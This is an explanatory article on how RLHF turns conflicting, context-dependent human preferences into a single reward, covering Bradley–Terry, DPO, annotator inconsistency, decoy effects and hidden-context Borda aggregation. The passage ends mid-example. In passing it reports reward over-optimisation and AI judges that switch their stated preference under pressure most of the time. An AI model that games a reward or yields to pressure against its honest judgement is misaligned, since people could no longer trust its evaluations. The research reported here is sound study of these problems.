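# Combining context-dependent and conflicting preferences into a single reward signal

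## How do comparisons between answers become a single reward?

Developers build a language model such as ChatGPT in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During post-training, developers adjust the model to give answers that people want. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program gives that answer a number called a reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. When a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the result determines the reward. Most questions can't be checked this way, so developers estimate the reward from judgements of answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

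The reward is a single number, but what people want from an answer varies with the setting and from person to person. Preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and sometimes they give no ranking at all. Fitting one number to them means choosing whose judgement counts and in which setting, and in standard practice those choices are built into a statistical formula from 1952.

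Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two common medicines together, and the model drafts two accurate replies. The short one states in two sentences that most healthy adults can take both at the normal dose, and that anyone on other medication should ask a pharmacist. The long one takes five paragraphs to give maximum doses, list the kidney and liver conditions that change the advice, describe warning signs, and note where the evidence is thin.

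### From a choice to a number

An early and well-documented version of the procedure produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs, which gave between six and 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single number. Finally, the team trained the language model to earn high rewards.

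For the medicines question, an annotator sees the prompt and both answers and picks one. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between the two for the latest models. The annotator is usually not the person who asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labelers had to infer the user's intent from the prompt alone and could skip a prompt if its task was very unclear. Their instructions also settled some conflicts in advance, putting helpfulness to the user first in the training comparisons but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even so, labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

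Many interfaces let raters compare two answers on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert describes how developers commonly reduce the reply to a binary signal before training. The "chosen" answer is the one the rater judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

To get from choices to numbers, the standard method assumes that every answer has a hidden reward and that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

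P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the reward of answer A, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The symbol σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and e is about 2.718. When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. As A's reward rises further above B's, the probability approaches but never reaches 1.

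The formula is much older than language models. In *Paired Comparisons*, Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians it is named after, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main uses of such comparisons. Other S-shaped curves would also work, and each corresponds to a different assumption about the random noise in people's choices (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). One argument for this curve is its simplicity. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a measure of simplicity for models of pairwise comparison and shows that Bradley–Terry scores highest on it under plausible constraints. That is a reason to try the formula first, but it doesn't show that human preferences follow it.

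Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, it means minimising the logistic loss:

Loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The average runs over all comparisons in the dataset, y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose, y⁻ is the one the annotator rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when chosen answers have much higher rewards than rejected ones.

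Suppose 100 annotators compare the two medicine answers and 80 choose the short one. With equal rewards the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3 in favour of the short answer it is 0.65, because the 20 choices that went the other way now add a great deal each. The minimum, 0.50, lies where σ(gap) equals 0.8 exactly, which gives

gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The fitted gap is thus the logarithm of the odds. A 50–50 split gives a gap of 0, and a split of 99 to 1 gives about 4.6.

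Real datasets seldom contain 100 judgements of one pair. The reward model is a large neural network, usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number, and it estimates the gap for a new pair from comparisons of similar answers to similar prompts. The 80% in the example is then the network's estimate from many similar pairs. If the network represents two medical questions similarly, comparisons of answers to one will also affect the rewards for answers to the other.

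Only differences in reward are meaningful here. Adding 10 to the reward of both medicine answers changes no predicted choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in the training step that follows. A reward of 2 therefore doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good. The zero point is arbitrary, so OpenAI's team chose to shift the rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

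### From the number to a trained model

The language model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

The average is over prompts x and answers y generated by the new policy π. The policy at the start of this step is π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same prompts and answers, where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x. The positive constant β sets how heavily this movement is penalized.

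The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that annotators compared. Without it, the policy would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

The objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy writes only the short and long medicine answers, equally often. With the gap of 1.39 and β = 1, the trained policy gives the short answer 80% of the time, the same share as the annotators. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 94%. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the short answer exceed a million to one, so the policy almost never gives the long answer, which a fifth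 of the annotators preferred. Halpern and colleagues conclude more generally that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a policy optimises against it.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it is subject to any problems that assumption causes.

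### Order and strength

The 100 annotators said which answer was better, but not by how much, so the gap of 1.39 reflects how often they preferred the short answer. Decision theorists distinguish ordinal utility, which carries only a ranking, from cardinal utility, whose intervals also mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why this distinction matters for averages. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the 5 is relabeled as 10, the four outcomes keep the same ranking, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble comes out ahead. The training objective above is an average over prompts and answers, so it uses rewards as cardinal numbers, although the data behind them are ordinal.

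The Bradley–Terry model assumes that if nearly everyone picks answer A over answer B, A must be far better. This is reasonable where people choose with random error and err less when more is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a case where the assumption fails. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and almost everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both splits are close to 100%, so the model gives both improvements a similar reward gap. Most datasets also compare a given pair only once, so they don't even show how often people prefer one answer to the other.

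Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred of the available models for every possible preference. The difficulty lies in trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one model improves the style of two answers, with each improvement worth 0.2 to the developer, and another removes a medical error, which is worth 100. The first model wins two of the three comparisons. Such trade-offs occur in training. By the end of a DPO run they tracked, the average loss had fallen, but the loss on 27% of the validation prompts had risen.

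Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators what they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Earlier researchers had avoided numerical ratings because they were noisy, badly calibrated and tiring to give. Five labelers supplied payments for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the payments predicted unseen payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices. This is good evidence that stated payments hold information that choices lack, but weaker evidence that they measure strength of preference correctly, because the test used the same kind of data as the training and the money was hypothetical. Comparing strength between people is harder still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who rank three cities identically, though one has always dreamed of visiting the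 top choice and the other merely dislikes it least. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by the spread of that labeler's own payments, which puts everyone on a common scale by assumption.

### What any single number presupposes

Even a reward that only has to give the better answer the higher number, without showing how much better it is, requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two answers, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. By a standard theorem, numbers can represent a preference ordering over a finite set of options exactly when the ordering meets both conditions.

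One half of the theorem follows from how numbers behave. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so scored answers always have a ranking. And no three numbers can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). This is true even if the reward is a weighted sum of several scores or comes from a rubric (a written list of criteria), because the result is still a single number.

Philosophers dispute whether rational preferences must be complete and whether they must be transitive. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair of options, but it is doubtful that anyone can rank teaching two more people to read against enabling two more people to reach sixty. Larry Temkin and others argue against transitivity on the grounds that different features can matter in different comparisons: speed between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. John Broome replies that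 the value of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. Defenders of transitivity add that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original car and less money. For reward modelling, this dispute matters less than what annotators actually choose. If their choices have gaps or loops, whether or not they should, no assignment of rewards reproduces them.

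The Bradley–Terry model requires more than a ranking of answers, because the gaps between their rewards must also add up. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the two gaps sum to 2.77, so the model must predict that 94% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of rewards can match all three percentages exactly. Fitting the model still gives every answer a reward. In the ideal case of unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, these rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the average probability that annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn rival.

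### Four problems in one example

The medicines question can go wrong for a single reward in four separate ways.

Preferences can depend on context. A healthy adult with a headache wants the short answer, but wants the long one when filling a pill box for a father with kidney disease. The wording of the question may not reveal which situation applies.

Two people in the same situation, with the same facts, may still disagree about which answer is better. One may prefer a short answer because long medical texts make her anxious, while the other wants an explanation because he distrusts advice without reasons. Giving the reward model more information about the situation does not remove this conflict.

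Majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third answer only refers the user to a pharmacist, most annotators might prefer the short answer to the long one because it is quicker, the long one to the referral because it is more informative, and the referral to the short one because it is safer. Each majority is clear, but no ranking of the three answers agrees with all of them.

A careful annotator who knows the user's situation may find two answers incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. This can happen when one answer is easier to read and the other gives a more complete warning, because there is no obvious way to weigh one quality against the other. Giving both answers the same reward would instead record them as equally good.

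A cycle becomes visible only when annotators compare three or more answers, but the other problems can all go unnoticed in a single pair. The 20 annotators who chose the long answer may have pictured a sicker patient, held different values, misread something, or found the two answers impossible to rank and picked one because the form required it. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. It therefore fits the same gap, 1.39, in every case.

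## Why does one person value the same answer differently in different settings?

A person can prefer the short medicine answer today and the long one tomorrow without changing their mind about anything. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgements explains how. A judgement is basic if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic if some circumstance could overturn it. "Cruelty is wrong" is basic for someone who would stand by it whatever the facts were. "The short answer is better" is non-basic for almost everyone, because a single new fact about the reader can reverse it.

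In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to reward modelling. They suggest that many comparisons of answers, perhaps most, require a non-basic judgement from the annotator. The better reply to a technical question may depend on the user's education, to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor, and to an etiquette question on where the user lives. They also built RPR, a dataset of comparisons in which the preference reverses when the context changes.

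In the medicines question, at least five features of the setting can change which answer is better while the question and both replies stay word for word the same:

- Reader: a nurse needs the maximum doses and the list of liver conditions, which a healthy adult with a headache would skip.
- Purpose: someone writing a leaflet for a clinic needs the long answer even if nobody in their own household is ill.
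- Stakes: a mistake costs far more when the patient has kidney disease.
- Recipient: a user who plans to forward the reply to a grandmother with little English needs the two sentences.
- Time pressure: someone looking after a feverish partner at three in the morning wants to know within seconds.

These features can favour different answers. If the feverish partner also has kidney disease, the stakes favour the long answer and the hour favours the short one. The person choosing may care about the same things in every setting, such as keeping the patient safe and sparing the reader's time, but prefer different answers because the facts differ.

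### What changes when judges learn the setting

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues measured how much judgements of answers depend on context that the question leaves out. They drew 3,580 questions from five language model test sets. GPT-4o labelled 76% of them as open-ended, about 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (a question could have several labels). Three models all labelled the same 1,881 questions as needing more context.

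For each of these, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, about nine per question on average. "Is coffee good for you?" might get the follow-up "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". People who checked a sample of 154 questions thought about 76% of the follow-ups were important.

Paid raters and AI judges then compared answers from three pairs of models. In the standard arrangement, nobody saw the follow-ups. In another, only the judges saw them. In the last, the models that wrote the answers saw them too. The human part comprised 2,700 ratings, with three raters for each comparison. For GPT-4o against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the shares of comparisons that each model won were as follows, with ties making up the rest:

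| Who saw the context | Human raters: GPT-4o / Gemini | AI judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Judges and answering models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

The middle row shows the effect of context on judgement alone, because the answers are the same as in the row above. There, context reversed the AI judges' ranking of the two models but barely changed the human raters' average win rates. The human ranking reversed only when the answers had changed as well, so that reversal may partly reflect GPT-4o's greater skill at adapting an answer to its reader. Average win rates can also hide reversals in individual comparisons. If context turns ten comparisons in GPT-4o's favour and ten others against it, the averages don't change.

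Malaviya and colleagues also measured agreement among judges, as the share of judgements that matched the majority for each comparison. A two-to-one split on every comparison would give 67%, and human raters without context scored only 66 to 71%. When the raters saw the context but the answers were unchanged, agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, but none of these rises was statistically significant. The only significant rise among human raters was from 66% to 75%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B, when the answering models had also seen the context. Agreement among AI judges rose by 8 to 11 points on unchanged answers, and all of these rises were significant.

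Human agreement was much higher, at 79 to 82%, when one answer met more of the follow-up requirements than the other. This fits the idea that raters without context imagine different readers and so judge by different standards, although such pairs are easier to tell apart in any case. With context, the share of judges' reasons that concerned style, tone or length was also 5 to 7 percentage points lower.

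An answer written without context still suits some readers better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well GPT-4o's default answers would serve different groups. It gave higher ratings for people with a basic grasp of the topic than for experts, and higher ratings for Western readers with middle or high incomes. Human ratings of the same answers correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28), so the finding about income is tentative.

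### One user with several preferences

The same person can also have opposite preferences in different settings. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one collaborator and computational methods with another. An assistant that has learned only that this user likes classical methods will get the emphasis wrong when the researcher writes with the second collaborator.

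CUPID contains 756 simulated histories, based on 252 invented people. Each history has eight past dialogues and a new request. In the dialogues, the user complains about drafts and hints at what is wrong until the assistant gets it right. In a third of the histories, the user holds an opposite preference in another context, and in another third, the user has abandoned an earlier preference. The model being tested must infer from the dialogues what the user wants this time.

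Kim and colleagues tested ten models from early 2025 or before. About half of what the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inferred was part of the true preference (49% precision), and it recovered 65% of the true preference (recall). Most models improved by 20 to 30 points when they received only the dialogues from the relevant context. When they received the preference itself, nine of the ten wrote answers that an AI judge scored above 8.5 out of 10. The main obstacle was therefore working out which earlier situation resembled the present one. In a sample of the worst inferences by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 86% took a preference from the wrong context.

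A language model invented these people and their preferences, so CUPID measures what models can infer, not how often real users want opposite things in different contexts.

Assistants with long-term memory can make the reverse mistake of applying a known preference where it doesn't belong. A user who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat does not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines 39 formal tasks, each addressed to a named recipient, with 10 user profiles of five style preferences each, for a total of 1,950 cases. Human annotators decided in advance which preferences suited which task, and Yoon and colleagues dropped cases on which reasonable people might differ.

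They report how often a model applied a preference that it should have left out, and how often it applied one that it should have used. They also repeated the test with an instruction to apply only suitable preferences:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% |
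| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% |

One model wrote a rental history for a tenant-screening company in the voice of a comedian. Every model could list the stored preferences in full, so memory was not the problem. Letting models reason before answering made them apply both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often, without making them more selective. The instruction helped far more, and it lowered the use of suitable preferences by less than four points. The models could evidently tell many of these cases apart but didn't do so by default.

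Newer models still have this difficulty when the setting is described only indirectly. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the stored preference and the request stay fixed and only the circumstances change, such as who else is present, the time available or the money left. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in the other. The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, got both situations right in 24 to 66% of pairs when they chose from four ready-made replies. When they wrote their own answers, they got both right in only 4 to 18% of pairs and applied the preference both times in at least 71%.

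Some of those failures are debatable. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5's advice to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later counted as a failure, but a user that particular might well have agreed. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, although a real user might find them useful.

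In both benchmarks, someone other than the user decided when a preference should apply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 users instead judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, one answer used the person's stored memories and the other did not. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%. When it was encouraged to use them wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these shares don't describe everyday use, but they show that users often reject an answer that fits what they once told the assistant about themselves.

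### When nothing in the setting has changed

People also choose differently when the setting stays the same. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so 58.6% of the time when their first preference had been slight and 73.9% of the time when it had been strong, though the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. For comparison, experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed with one another on 71.4% of pairs of research reports, though the task and participants were different.

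A repeat rate of 68% has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a person has a stable preference in every pair and picks the preferred answer with probability p each time, independently. Leaving ties aside, two judgements then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. The result therefore fits someone who prefers one answer in every pair and picks it four times out of five. It fits equally well someone who has a firm preference in 36% of the pairs and chooses at random in the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Asking again and averaging recovers the preference in the first case, but in the second the person has no preference in most of the pairs. Two judgements per pair cannot distinguish these cases, but more repeats could.

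Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should make this distinction before they combine anyone's judgements. They use two ideas from survey research. A non-attitude is a reply that someone with no opinion gives because they were asked for one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave replies that were close to random. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries some information about what the person cares about, but it may differ on another occasion, when other considerations come to mind.

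They looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, a person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can come across as balanced or evasive, and either reading is reasonable. Because the 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

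Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for framing effects, where rewording the same content changes people's judgement. In a well-known example, people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". The researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, and compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a rating of 0 to a rephrased version.

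Such inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating gap may be partly mechanical, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The wording of the question also affects annotators' choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in a simple driving game. They taught every participant the same scoring rules, so that all had the same goal, and then showed them pairs of routes. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about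 immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the route that had collected more points so far. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted choices towards a standard the experimenters had not intended. These experiments show that wording can matter, but they had nine or ten people per group and used routes instead of text, so they provide little evidence of how much wording matters for chatbot answers.

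### The other answers on the screen

A judgement can also depend on which other answers the annotator sees. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options, rules this out because the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. A weaker requirement, called regularity, is only that adding an option can't make anyone more likely to choose an existing one.

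Human choices violate both. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the decoy effect with phones. Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone, Brand 3, costs more than Brand 2 and has a rating between the two. Hardly anyone should want Brand 3, but adding it can lead people to switch from Brand 1 to Brand 2, which looks good by comparison. The marketing researchers Huber, Payne and Puto first demonstrated the effect. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* treats their study as a landmark because regularity had held in every earlier test.

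*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) defines other effects of the option set. An extreme option can make the option next to it attractive as a compromise. If the annotator of the medicine answers also sees a twenty-page reply, the five-paragraph one becomes the moderate choice. An option can also lose support to a near copy of itself. For example, a second two-sentence reply would split the choices of people who want something short.

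*DeepHalo* (2026) sets out a general way to write such effects. For an answer A in a set S of answers on the screen,

u(A in S) = v(A) + Σ v(A; B) + Σ v(A; B, C) + …

Here u(A in S) is the value of A to a chooser who sees the whole set S, and v(A) is its value independent of the other answers. The term v(A; B) is how much the presence of answer B changes that value, and v(A; B, C) is the further change when B and C are both present. The sums run over all the other answers in the set and all pairs of them, and further terms cover larger groups. An ordinary reward model keeps only v(A). Omitting the other terms matters for data like InstructGPT's, because a pair taken from a longer ranking does not record the other answers the chooser saw.

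It is uncertain how strong these effects are for chatbot answers. According to *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, researchers have found the decoy effect in choices between gambles, in judgements of shapes and even in slime mould, but some recent work casts doubt on how robust it is when people choose consumer products. A decoy can also make people favour the other option. In an example from *Deviations of rational choice*, someone is choosing between an orange and a fruit-flavoured candy bar. Adding a small clementine may make the orange more attractive by drawing attention to freshness, while a clementine starting to go mouldy may favour the candy bar. Language models from 2023 also gave mixed results. Itzhak and colleagues found that when a decoy favoured the more expensive product, Mistral-Instruct chose that product more often and Flan-T5 chose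 it less often.

### Telling a context effect from an unstable judgement

Three checks help show whether the setting is responsible for a change in someone's preference between two answers: whether the change repeats, whether the person endorses it, and whether a reason explains it. The person with the pill box passes all three, while the annotator who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100 points passes none. The person with the pill box will want the long answer every time they fill the box, they stand by wanting the short one for their own headache, and kidney disease explains the difference.

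People's judgements can differ even when the setting stays the same, so checking for repetition requires a baseline. If someone picks the preferred answer four times out of five, the figure that fits the three-day test, two of their judgements of the same pair in one setting will differ 32% of the time. If a new setting fully reverses the preference, judgements from the two settings will differ 68% of the time. A single switch is therefore weak evidence that the setting changed the preference. An experimenter needs to ask the same people about many pairs, both across settings and again within one setting, and compare how often their judgements differ in each case. Malaviya and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because each rater worked in only one of their three arrangements.

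Repetition is an unreliable criterion. Framing and decoy effects can recur reliably, which is how experimenters find them, and an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will consistently judge the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency tests miss this last problem and recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find it. Answers can also change for a good reason, such as when a person learns something between two sessions.

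An experimenter can check endorsement by showing the person both judgements and asking whether they stand by both. The annotator who rated one reactor prompt 100 and its twin 0 would presumably want to correct one of the ratings. But people also endorse choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

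Many of them justified the answer they had rejected. One participant had picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so some of these people may have forgotten what they had read. Showing both answers and both settings together would test endorsement more fairly.

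AI judges can also be misled about which answer they preferred. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer, and nine almost always objected. But when Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In a separate test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to switch, and the median model did so 91% of the time.

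Wu's participants also show why having a reason is not enough, since people can produce one for either answer. Researchers can too, and the clementine example comes with a plausible story for each direction. *Learning What to Want* even presents the decoy effect as a sensible inference. It says people treat the options as evidence about their situation and combine that evidence with what they have preferred in similar situations. A reason carries more weight if somebody states it in advance and it predicts new choices. If kidney disease explains why someone prefers the long medicine answer, that person should also want detail about other drugs that strain the kidneys, but not about cough sweets for a healthy friend.

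If the decoy effect is an inference of this kind, it could pass all three checks, which would make it hard to tell a context effect from an unstable judgement. When designing a reward, it then helps to ask whether whatever changed the judgement will still be present when a user reads the answer. The father's kidney disease will be, but a third answer on the annotator's screen usually won't, because most users see only one reply. A reward meant for those users should therefore exclude the third answer's influence, even if the annotator had good reason to be swayed by it.

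## What does a reward model do with context it cannot see?

Annotators who compare the two medicine answers may picture different patients, but the reward model receives only the question and the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that standard training combines judgements from different hidden contexts in the same way as Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The rule ignores how strongly they prefer it, so a large benefit to a few people can count for very little.

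### A value that depends on something unrecorded

Let u(A, z) be the value, or utility, of answer A when the hidden context is z. For the medicines question, z might be 0 for a healthy patient and 1 for a patient with kidney disease. In each context the annotator picks the answer with the higher value, so choices vary only because z varies:

P(A over B) = Pr[u(A, z) > u(B, z)] + ½ · Pr[u(A, z) = u(B, z)]

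Pr is the probability over a randomly drawn context, and ties count as half. If 80% of annotators picture a healthy patient, 80% choose the short answer, even though no annotator is unsure or mistaken.

The same notation covers four quite different situations:

- Missing facts: z is something the annotator knew or assumed, such as the state of the patient's kidneys.
- Mixed instructions: some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and z is the instruction each of them followed.
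- Different people: z is the annotator, and each annotator has their own values.
- Noise: z is a set of random errors, one for each answer, added to values that stay the same.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. A short proof connects this rule to the Bradley–Terry model.

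Fix a prompt and suppose that both answers in each comparison come independently from the same distribution. With unlimited data, the logistic loss becomes

L(r) = −average of P(A over B) · log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where the average runs over all pairs. A small change in r(A) alone changes this loss at a rate proportional to

average over B of [σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A over B)]

At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, so

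average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average over B of P(A over B)

The right side is the Borda score of A. Every answer is compared with the same rivals, so the left side depends on A only through r(A), and it rises whenever r(A) rises. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to hidden context in RLHF.

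The equation means that the fit reproduces each answer's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against a particular rival. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has three answers. A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, B is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2. If the three appear equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C:

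| Comparison | True share | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

B gets the highest reward because its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A. However, most people prefer A to each of the others, and A's average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C.

The theorem has three conditions. The data must be unlimited, so that the win rates are exact. Training must be able to set each answer's score independently, whereas a real reward model is a network whose parameters affect many answers at once. The distribution of answers drawn for comparison must also stay fixed. In the example, A would overtake B if C made up less than a quarter of those answers. The ranking of two answers depends on what else is in the dataset, so adding near-copies of an answer can change the ranking.

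Common changes to the training procedure also change the voting rule. Before fitting the reward model, many developers replace several judgements of a pair with the majority judgement. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). This would put A first, but would also treat a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for combining preferences, and *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs losses that correspond to other classical voting rules.

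### A minority with much at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a drawback of the Borda rule with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content.

Suppose the grant information is worth −1 to 80% of students, because it wastes a little of their time, and +10 to the other 20%, while other content is worth 0 to everyone. Then

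expected utility of the grant information = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

fitted reward gap = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39

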